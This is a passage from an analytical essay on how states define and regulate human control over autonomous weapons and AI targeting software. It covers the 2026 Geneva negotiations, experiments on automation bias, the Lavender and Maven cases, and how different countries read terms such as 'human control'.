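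Opponents said that these were not agreed terms in humanitarian law and that states understood them differently. A delegation at the group's sixth meeting noted, according to the United Nations transcript, that they also have separate technical meanings. The same delegation supported adding "adequately", so that a weapon would need to be predictable and explainable only enough to inform human judgement. Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" because the law judges an attack by what people could expect beforehand and does not demand perfect prediction.

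That qualifier answers most of the objection to predictability, but explainability is harder to require. Engineers can explain that a Harpy dived at a transmitter because the signal matched one in its memory. They often cannot explain why image-recognition software classified a particular lorry as military. They can measure how often the software is wrong, and careful tests might show that it makes fewer mistakes than a tired soldier. A strict explainability rule would keep that software out of weapons even if it protected civilians better, but a loose rule would allow software that has learned to recognise mud tracks instead of lorries, and nobody would notice the error until drivers changed their route.

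The report's replacement is milder. As the chair summarised it, states must ensure that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". He had explained the day before adoption that actual understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that understanding is possible. An army could then comply by keeping a good technical manual, even if the commander never read it. The December draft had gone further by asking for testing, and for training for the chain of command and operators, so that people did understand a weapon's limits. The replacement would not prevent the failure that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described, in which the programmers understand a weapon but the commanders who use it do not.

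### Humanitarian law or something wider

Accounts of the final report differ on which law human control must help uphold. Human Rights Watch concludes that states narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The chair, presenting the report a few days after its adoption, said it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict" (United Nations transcript).

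The drafting history favours the chair's version. The United States had proposed that wording on 1 September, and Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia supported or could accept it. Israel wanted the text to refer only to humanitarian law but said it could consider the American proposal. Two days later, the chair told delegations that he had aligned the paragraphs on the governing law and on human control with the convention's preamble, which refers to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict.

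The difference affects what a victim could claim. Australia thought the American phrase would include the law of state responsibility, under which a government must provide reparation for harm it unlawfully causes. Norway thought it would also include human rights law, to the extent that it applies during a war. A text limited to humanitarian law would leave out both.

Human Rights Watch is still right that the scope shrank. The earlier drafts required human control for compliance with international law generally, and put humanitarian law first. The earlier wording could have covered police or border guards using an autonomous weapon in peacetime, but neither version of the final wording would.

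### More supporters, and the same two objections

Support for a treaty grew while the text got weaker. In September 2025, Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) had the support of 39 parties to the convention and three observer states. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties. Human Rights Watch reported 76 such states at the end of the September session, 70 of them parties, or about 55% of the convention's 128 parties.

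The campaign's November figure was 98 states, according to Jurist, but it is not directly comparable because it includes governments that were only "open to" negotiating a binding instrument as well as those that supported one.

The General Assembly had also pushed in this direction. In its 2025 resolution, it asked the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). It also reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. That principle stayed in every Geneva draft, presumably because it adds no new obligations.

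The expert group's report recommended that the parties use the November review conference to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and to decide by consensus how the work would continue. Austria held that the agreed elements had to become the basis for negotiations, because another mandate for discussion would not settle what the last week had left open. Türkiye had joined the consensus but stated that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Both governments could accept the recommendations, which did not say whether the work should lead to negotiations on such an instrument.

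The conference ran a day over, to Saturday 21 November. The majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections, argued that existing law was enough, and pointed to a 2024 paper in which it had asked the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent a negotiating mandate.

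Jurist reports that the expert group will instead "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

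Thöni's description is defensible, because the group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument and it must now produce the instrument. But the undecided legal form will make drafting harder. In September the chair had to delete a paragraph because some states would not accept "shall" and he thought "should" was too weak for duties that already existed. From 2027, the group must choose between those two words in almost every clause before it knows whether it is writing a treaty.

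## Whether a human who approves an attack is in control: the evidence

In experiments, cadets and soldiers did not automatically approve a machine's recommendations, and in several studies they trusted the machine too little. But most participants could examine the evidence and form their own opinion. An officer clearing a queue of Maven's suggestions may have neither the evidence nor the time to do this. Accounts of air defence crews and of Israeli targeting in Gaza suggest that approval can become a formality under those conditions. The pace of the 2026 strikes on Iran is publicly known, but there is no public information about the quality of the checking.

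Psychologists contrast automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than human judgment. Both can lead to civilian deaths, since an officer may accept a wrongly identified target or ignore a correct warning that a building is a school.

### What the experiments found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, how well tested the adviser was, and whether its opinion was right.

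People with a moderate background in AI changed their answer after AI advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include sensible corrections as well as mistakes, so they are not error rates.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted the participant, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

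Those percentages understate how common both errors were, because the totals include trials where the error was impossible, such as trials with correct advice when counting how often people followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were clearly less prone to automation bias, but they were no better at accepting help when they needed it.

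In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a person approaching friendly soldiers. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot the person with a simulated gun. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one series, cadets made more wrong decisions when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle, and correct labels did not prevent this. The experimenters had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may explain why they ignored the labels almost completely. With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

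*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people played a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and players had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random before they decided whether to fire a missile. When it disagreed, players reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about whether to kill 61.9% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

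The difference most likely arose because Holbrook's players could not check the answer. They could look at the image for as long as they liked, but the mark that gave the answer was no longer visible, and those who deferred had been less sure of their first answers. The Australian cadets could watch the person on the screen, and Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in rounds where the aircraft's features were visible enough to identify it. If so, an officer who cannot see why Maven marked a lorry is closer to Holbrook's players than to the cadets. The comparison is loose because the robot smiled and said "I don't agree", and Maven does neither.

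*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a more realistic system, a replica of real targeting software (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

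This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's, but it does not show that they examine either carefully enough. If participants approved 90% of human recommendations and 80% of the software's, they would count as averse to the algorithm, even though they might still be approving too many strikes.

Three features of real targeting are mostly missing from these studies. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. But Maven's suggestion comes first, so the officer has no earlier judgement to defend. Kahn and colleagues could not measure what people overlook when a system gives no alert, such as a clinic that the software has not marked. None of these experiments tested officers taking advice from a language model, which can write a fluent justification for a wrong target. Lushenko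 (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at US war colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions, not about how they approve targets.

### Air defence crews

Air defence crews have worked with automated targeting for decades. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made these failures worse.

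In *Meaning-Less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts found that operators of such systems had kept a formal role in decisions to fire but had lost much of the understanding and time they needed to question the machine. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on drones that accompany crewed fighters, cites their work for the point that some systems run so fast that their controllers feel outpaced and overwhelmed.

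This loss can happen without anyone deciding to remove the human. Engineers automate detection, then tracking, then classification, each for a good reason. The operator still approves each attack but gets less practice at the work that would show when to refuse. In an emergency, the operator must judge within seconds a situation that only the computer has been following.

A veto does not prevent every disaster either. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification, when deferring to it would have saved the passengers.

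Nadibaidze and Bode (2025) later turned such findings into a definition in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*. They say that people exercise agency if they can understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. A Patriot operator who has a veto but only a few seconds to use it, and a poor grasp of the software, can act but can hardly understand or deliberate. This definition is close to the NATO team's scale for human control and applies equally to weapons and software that only recommends targets.

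### Lavender

The best-known report of humans approving attacks in name only concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of his investigation, the software gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a Hamas militant. *Algorithmic targeting* (2025), from the Belgian peace research institute GRIP, says that Lavender helped list 37,000 people as potential targets in the first weeks of the war.

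Abraham's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that the army had checked a sample and knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would catch women listed by mistake but not male civilians.

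The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the requirements of international law.

Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also say that the early claim that operators had only seconds per target was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. An article in the NZ Herald describes a fuller procedure, in which an intelligence analyst vets recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets. But that description covers tunnels, rockets and other military targets, so it does not show how officers reviewed the people on Lavender's list.

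The 20-second figure is therefore a serious allegation from insiders, but not an established average. If the explanation about confidence levels is correct, the important decision is where to set the score at which a man becomes a target, but that would not make the approvals any more careful. A commander who lowers the score from 90 to 70 may add thousands of names. The commander is in control of that choice, but the officer who approves each name may still have very little to decide.

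### How long a check takes

An officer can approve 100 recommendations in about 33 minutes by spending 20 seconds on each, but would need 16 hours and 40 minutes, or just over two eight-hour shifts, to spend ten minutes on each.

Suppose that ten of the 100 recommendations are wrong, and that a 20-second look catches one of them while a ten-minute check against a second source catches eight. These catch rates are invented. The quick reviewer approves nine wrong targets and the slow one approves two. The slow review takes about 16 more hours and prevents seven mistaken approvals, which is a little over two hours for each mistake prevented.

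If better software makes only two errors in 100, the same extra hours prevent between one and two mistakes, and a commander will be tempted to cut them. But if the software also produces recommendations five times as fast, the army will receive 500 in the same period, and ten will still be wrong. Reviewers may also become less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

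### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and 13,000 within a month. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

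A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each, because many teams can work in parallel and planners probably chose many of the first day's targets long before. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a campaign group's paper, goes further and argues that realistic conditions systematically turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". Neither account gives the time officers took or the share of recommendations they rejected, which would settle the matter.

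An army that selects targets quickly can still have enough people to check each one properly. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 officers. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American corps with twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army could assign a small fraction of the staff it saves to checking targets. Ten minutes would be too long for a missile launcher that is about to drive away, but most airfields and headquarters will still be in place.

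An officer looking carefully at the screen might not have caught the worst known error of the campaign. Qalyoen (2026), in *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making*, a bachelor's thesis that collects press reports, says that a strike on a school in Minab, allegedly caused by outdated imagery, killed more than 150 people. News reports linked AI to the targeting, but its role remains unproven, and the Pentagon said it was investigating. If old images were the cause, an officer could have studied them for an hour and still approved the strike, and a recent photograph or a local telephone directory would have been more useful than extra time.

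Evidence that AI has made American targeting safer is also missing. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, and it found no sign that the software had reduced that harm. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, since the pattern of fighting and the rules for strikes may have changed at the same time. But it undercuts the claim that AI has already been shown to make strikes more precise in practice.

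Shereshevsky argues that AI could lead to far more destruction than anyone had considered, even if officers checked every target perfectly and every attack they approved was lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies used to leave many targets alone partly because they could not find them all. He compares a hypothetical human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or over 18,000 a year. He says it is still an open question whether commanders without the software would show more restraint in a bitter war.

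### What might make approval real

Researchers have proposed many remedies but tested few of them on officers approving real targets. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 specialists. It recommends setting limits on a system's use early, keeping developers and users in contact, and training everyone involved throughout the system's life. These suggestions are sensible, but the project did not measure whether they reduce errors.

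The West Point results give some support to training. Cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still being tested, which suggests that they considered evidence of reliability. However, Kahn and colleagues did not assign people to training at random. Knowledge of AI also did not predict automation bias once they accounted for membership of West Point, so military education, selection or motivation could explain the cadets' results. Given the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, a short course might also move people from ignorance to overconfidence.

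Interface design can change decisions, though not always for the better. In the Israeli experiments, detailed information made participants as willing to approve targets proposed by the software as those proposed by human officers. That is an improvement if the software is right, but a persuasive explanation could also lead people to approve a bad target. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that designs work best when they make people verify the output independently, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

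An army could therefore ask one analyst to identify a vehicle from the raw video before seeing the software's label. If the analyst and the software disagreed, someone else would look. This would restore the independent first answer that participants gave in the experiments, but it would require more staff.

The case for limiting the pace of approvals depends more on how long checks take than on how time pressure affects people's judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using AI, notes that some experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. But nobody can open a second intelligence file, read it and compare it with a video in 20 seconds. A limit could apply to the number of approvals per officer per shift, with an exception for incoming fire, because a fixed minimum time per approval might only make officers wait before clicking.

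A recorded reason for each approval would show what the officer had relied on. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, provides indirect evidence that accountability helps. Students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The record would be of little use if officers could choose "meets criteria" from a menu, or if the software drafted the reason for them. An investigator could check a specific reason, such as "Two military trucks left this depot at 04:10, confirmed by a second drone."

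Armies could also test whether officers notice mistakes. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners spot them. A headquarters could do the same during exercises by adding ten targets that officers should reject to a list of 100. If officers approved nine of the ten, the army would learn before a mistaken strike that its approval step did not work.

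For errors that are not caught, Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Shereshevsky proposes limiting strikes that rely on decision-support software. Such strikes could be presumed unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or the army could use the software only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by hiding among more civilians.

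### Which formulas would catch a nominal approval

If an officer approved 100 of Maven's suggestions in 33 minutes, rejected none and consulted no second source, a rule that a human must authorise every attack would allow it. The phrases "human-centred" and "people-centred" would also allow it on their own, because a human made each decision and the army can say that precise strikes protect civilians.

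This arrangement would fall short under the detailed versions of human control. Article 36 requires information about the target and more than pressing a button in response to a computer. Boulanin and colleagues would treat the arrangement as an autonomous weapon, because nobody deliberated about any particular target. The Geneva draft would probably not cover it, since the states negotiating the draft have not adopted that view and Maven's officer formally selects the targets.

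The American standard might not rule it out either. Directive 3000.09 sets no pace for approvals, and an officer who trusted the software would have acted in good faith. The word "care" in the American proposal could be grounds for objecting, but only if states agreed that care includes checking a second source.

The Red Cross's version of "human-centred" would apply most directly to the officer's case, because it covers decision-support software and calls for people to understand the software's output and decide at human speed. The Seoul Blueprint would be relevant if the officer could not explain why Maven had marked the targets. The Chinese defence ministry's warning against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" fits the example well but sets no threshold. China's promise of human control may not cover Maven.

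Existing law may be stricter than several of the formulas. If the army had the staff and intelligence to check a fixed target properly but the officer spent only 20 seconds on it, it would be hard to argue that the army had done everything feasible to verify the target. To establish whether it had, an investigator would need to know when the officer opened each file, what they looked at and how many suggestions they had ever refused.

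## Whether one phrase can mean the same thing in different strategic cultures

An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds meets the requirements of some of these phrases and breaches others. Two governments could apply the same phrase and disagree about whether the officer meets its requirements. A common explanation is that they have different strategic cultures, meaning settled beliefs and habits about threats, force and command. If the meaning of "human control" depends on culture, diplomats could agree on the wording of a treaty while their armies followed different rules.

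Countries with very different strategic cultures can agree on a particular case, as China and the United States did in 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But their use of the same phrase is poor evidence that they would agree on other cases.

### What strategic culture can explain

Jack Snyder, an American political scientist, introduced the term "strategic culture" in a 1977 report on Soviet nuclear strategy for the RAND Corporation. American planners hoped that a nuclear war could stay limited if both sides showed restraint. Snyder doubted that Soviet officers, trained in different institutions and shaped by memories of different wars, would recognise American restraint or show restraint in return.

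The same doubt applies to human control. American forces teach officers to act on a superior's intent without waiting for detailed orders, so an American officer may hear "human control" as a threat to the commander's freedom. The Chinese army answers to the Communist Party, and its officers may take the words to mean that no weapon acts without authority from above. China's 2025 white paper does connect human control with preventing unauthorised actions. But explanations like these are easy to write after learning each government's position.

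Critics think the idea of strategic culture explains too much. Alastair Iain Johnston argued in 1995 that many writers counted a country's behaviour as part of its culture and then used the culture to explain the behaviour. Such a theory can't be proved wrong, because it can attribute Beijing's decision to restrict a weapon to a culture of restraint and a decision to build it to another strand of the same culture. In a study of Ming dynasty China, Johnston found that officials justified policy with ideas drawn from Confucian texts but acted on a much harsher set. States could likewise be using "people-centred" and "appropriate human judgement" to justify their policies.

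Culture also changes slowly, so it is a poor explanation for positions on military AI that have changed quickly. The United States reversed its vote on military AI in the General Assembly after a change of president. The Indian and Pakistani armies descend from the same colonial force, yet Pakistan wants a binding treaty and India does not. Interests and governments explain these cases better than culture does. Culture may still affect how an officer reads an order, but that is a narrower claim and easier to test.

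### The same words, reasons or verdicts

Two governments can agree on a phrase, on the reasons for it, or on how it applies to a particular case, without agreeing on the other two.

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts. In Washington, "strategic stability" usually means reducing the risk of war between rivals. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave it a wider meaning that included American respect for China's "core interests". Beijing called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, while the White House summary left Taiwan out. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The two governments' wording also differed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic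 Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and four months later the Chinese list of agreed outcomes had added "respect".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often agree on what to do in a case without agreeing on why. One person wants to save a species for its own sake, another because it might yield a medicine, and both vote for the same nature reserve. Sunstein thought this was how courts and mixed societies function, since nobody has to give up a deeply held principle. He also noted that people can agree on an abstraction, such as free speech, while disagreeing about what it protects.

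The Geneva text on autonomous weapons is mostly an agreement on abstractions. This has been useful because governments that reject each other's theories of control have still listed limits on targets, area and time. The conflict returns when those limits have to be applied. Within a country, judges eventually decide what free speech covers, but no court routinely decides how large a search area is too large. Each army therefore decides for itself and may never learn that its neighbour has decided differently.

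Some philosophers would expect the disagreement to last. W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that certain concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". These concepts express approval and have several parts that people can reasonably rank in different orders, and their users know that others rank the parts differently. Human control fits this description fairly well, since the term expresses approval and one government can give most weight to information about the target and another to a working off-switch.

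But Gallie also required an original example that all sides admire and claim to follow, and human control lacks one. Artillery crews have been firing at targets they can't see for more than a century, so the obvious candidate, a soldier who sees an enemy and decides to fire, doesn't work. A government might also use Gallie's theory as an excuse, since nobody can prove that it misapplied a concept with no settled application. Much of the dispute over human control is factual rather than philosophical, such as how often software mistakes civilian trucks for military ones and how long an officer needs to open and read a second intelligence file.

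The political scientist Antje Wiener interviewed officials and other professionals in Brussels, London and Berlin for *The Invisible Constitution of Politics* (2008), and found that people read the same norms differently depending on their background and daily experience. On this theory, diplomats who have met in Geneva for ten years may understand one another better than they understand the officers at home who will use the weapons. The important difference in culture would then be between the foreign ministry and the army. Wiener thinks disagreement over norms makes them more legitimate, provided that the people who must live under a norm get a chance to dispute it, though civilians near a target hardly ever get that chance.

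### Four cases

Applying the formulas to particular weapons shows more than comparing definitions does. These four cases are invented, but each resembles something armies do or might do.

On the open sea, a crew member switches a ship's anti-missile gun to automatic mode. The gun then fires at anything that approaches the ship fast enough and on the right course. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in about 17 seconds, so the crew member can stop the gun but cannot usefully consider each target.

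A commander sends a loitering munition to spend two hours searching part of a city for military trucks. Enemy jamming has cut the radio link, so nobody can recall the munition.

In a hypothetical case, software identifies 100 men as probable militants, and an officer spends 20 seconds approving each name. Insiders alleged this pace for the Israeli system Lavender.

If warning software reports incoming missiles, a national leader has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to order a nuclear launch in response.

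In the table, "(i)" marks an inference from a formula's content. The other entries follow published texts.

| Case | Human control (Article 36) | Human judgement (United States) | Human-centred (Red Cross, summits) | People-centred (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Allowed if the crew understand the sensor and limit its use (i) | Exempt from senior review if supervised and aimed only at objects | Allowed against missiles (i) | Allowed if the crew can stop it at any time (i) |
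| Munition over a city | Forbidden, because nobody reassesses the attack (i) | Allowed if senior officials approved the weapon and the commander judged the attack lawful (i) | Red Cross: forbidden. Summits: undecided (i) | Undecided, being neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" (i) |
| Target list | Forbidden, because the officer lacks information (i) | Probably allowed, since no text sets a pace (i) | Red Cross: fails the test of human speed. Summits: doubtful (i) | Undecided (i) |
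| Nuclear launch | A human must decide, with adequate information (i) | A human must decide | Humans must also control what informs and executes the decision | A human must decide |

The four formulas give nearly the same answer for the gun and the nuclear launch order, but different answers for the munition and the list. Those last two cases are much closer than a nuclear launch to what armies have been doing in recent wars.

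Whether the two rules agree on the gun depends on the ship's surroundings. If the ship sails into a strait below an airline route, a supporter of Article 36's standard might want the automatic mode switched off, while the Pentagon's exemption would still apply. Two rules can therefore look alike in a single case but lead to different decisions a few hundred kilometres away.

The columns also do not represent cultures. Germany and India have little in common in their military histories, but both might allow some version of the munition because both accept that most control can be exercised beforehand.

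Twelve of the sixteen entries are inferences, because governments rarely say publicly how they would judge particular cases. For example, a Chinese official could say that Beijing would forbid the kind of list in the third row, and nothing Beijing has published would contradict that.

### Chinese and American work on terms

Even the terms used alongside "human control" are unsettled. In *"Autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play*, a study of Chinese and American military policies, Bächle and Bareis (2022) observed that it often remains unclear which technologies "autonomous weapon systems" refers to, or in what sense they are autonomous.

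Chinese and American experts have tried to find differences in meaning one term at a time. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, led the Chinese side's work and published its definitions as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The Chinese group included two academics from the army's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

They wrote that "meaningful human control" is a concept from scholars' papers and "not an official military term". In an article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako writes that Chinese delegates in Geneva have repeatedly insisted on that same concept. He may be paraphrasing, since Chinese papers usually use only "human control". But if both accounts are right, China's diplomats have spent years defending a phrase that its army has not adopted, a kind of gap that Wiener's theory predicts.

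The group then offered its own understanding of the phrase, which is that a person should confirm the system's work at critical points, such as when it verifies the target, when it aims and before it strikes. Read literally, this forbids the ship's gun, because nobody confirms each burst, and permits the target list, because an officer confirmed every name. Article 36's standard would probably permit the gun and forbid the list. Two experts could therefore both endorse "meaningful human control" in English and disagree about two of the four cases.

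The glossary also has an entry for "controllability", which it equates with "human control". Under this definition, human judgement is part of research, development, deployment and use, and people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate what the system does. The ship's gun meets the definition if its crew can switch it off. The entry combines judgement and control, which American diplomats have worked hard to keep separate.

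The most worrying entry is the routine-looking "target confirmation", a step in which *the AI system* checks a target's identity and establishes that it is "a legitimate object of attack under the laws of war". A separate step, "decision confirmation", provides for a review of the system's decision but doesn't specify that a person conducts it. If a Chinese officer using the glossary's term said over a crisis line that a target had been confirmed, the officer might mean that the software had checked it, while an American listener would probably assume that a person had.

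Other differences turned out to be small. The group found no exact Chinese equivalent for "chain of command" and proposed "command relationship", a line of authority from the top of the command structure to the basic combat unit, which an American would recognise. In the glossary, a Chinese commander's decision begins with understanding the superior's intentions, as it does under the American doctrine that supposedly sets the two armies apart.

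These experts' findings are interim and do not bind the Chinese government. The English text may also be less precise than the Chinese. Still, a few scholars without access to classified information found a disagreement about who confirms a target, which had not emerged in ten years of speeches about human control.

### What armies do and what regions want

Armies may settle the meaning of these phrases by what they do, whatever their diplomats sign. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss et al., 2023) argues that repeated practice creates norms, or shared ideas of what is appropriate. Engineers may widen a weapon's target profile so that it misses fewer real targets, but the wider profile also covers more things that nobody meant to attack. Operators get used to having a few seconds to veto an attack. After some years the arrangement seems normal, and a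 rule that requires "appropriate" judgement then permits it.

Bode and colleagues compared China, Russia and the United States. In Geneva, China supported a narrow ban, Russia opposed any binding instrument, and the United States stressed the humanitarian benefits of autonomy. But Bode and colleagues conclude that all three damaged the chances of regulation by developing and testing weapons with autonomous functions.

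The comparison supports Johnston's side of the argument about culture. Three countries with different political systems and military traditions gave different reasons for doing similar things, so the reasons explain little of what they did. The comparison doesn't prove that their officers treat the weapons alike, because public documents are better evidence of what a state buys than of how its crews behave. The study also predates most of the fighting in which armies have used AI heavily.

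One of its examples shows how hard it is to reach a verdict even on a well-known case. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya, apparently without direct human control. The head of the manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button. Outsiders have struggled to verify which mode the weapon was in. Two governments with identical standards could reach opposite verdicts on the attack because they believe different accounts of it.

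The widest recent survey of governments' views comes from five meetings that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, facilitated in 2025 before the third summit on military AI. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened them in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, each for a different region. Yasmin Afina attended all five and concluded in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that there was "no single pathway" to responsible use. Security environments, legal traditions, perceived threats and levels of technology shaped what governments wanted. Governments agreed more clearly than in 2024 on some concerns, including compliance with international law, reducing risk, dealing with industry and turning principles into practice.

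Only some of those four influences are cultural. A government that fears armed groups with cheap drones is responding to a nearby threat, and might want the same rules even if its officers had trained elsewhere. States within the regions also disagree sharply. France and the United States belonged to the same consultation but differ on whether to regulate autonomous weapons.

The Latin American and Caribbean meeting covered policing, border security and organised crime as well as the armed forces, because soldiers in the region often do such work. There, the human at the centre may be a migrant or a suspect. A European diplomat who pictures an artillery officer and a Latin American diplomat who pictures a border patrol can agree on "human-centric" AI without noticing that they have different people in mind.

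UNIDIR also ran a tabletop exercise at each meeting. Participants worked through a fictional scenario and decided which assurances they would demand before buying electronic warfare tools, swarms of surveillance drones and decision-support software. Afina reports that the exercise reinforced the importance of design choices, user interfaces, procurement guidelines and record-keeping for accountability. This method is better than asking people whether they support a principle, because a buyer who has to rank audit logs against field tests must reveal some priorities. However, the participants had chosen to attend meetings on responsible AI, and their views may not match those of the officers who write their countries' contracts.

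### The nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording, as reported in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS who worked on its glossary, describes the commitment in almost the same words, so here the two sides share a phrase. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, calls the commitment "a valuable precedent".

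The United States and China also share the verdict, although their nuclear systems differ greatly. An American president can order a launch alone, and the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. China has made that promise since 1964, and a launch order there would presumably come from the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Sunstein's account fits well because the two governments reached the same answer without agreeing about much else.

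#### Why this case was easier

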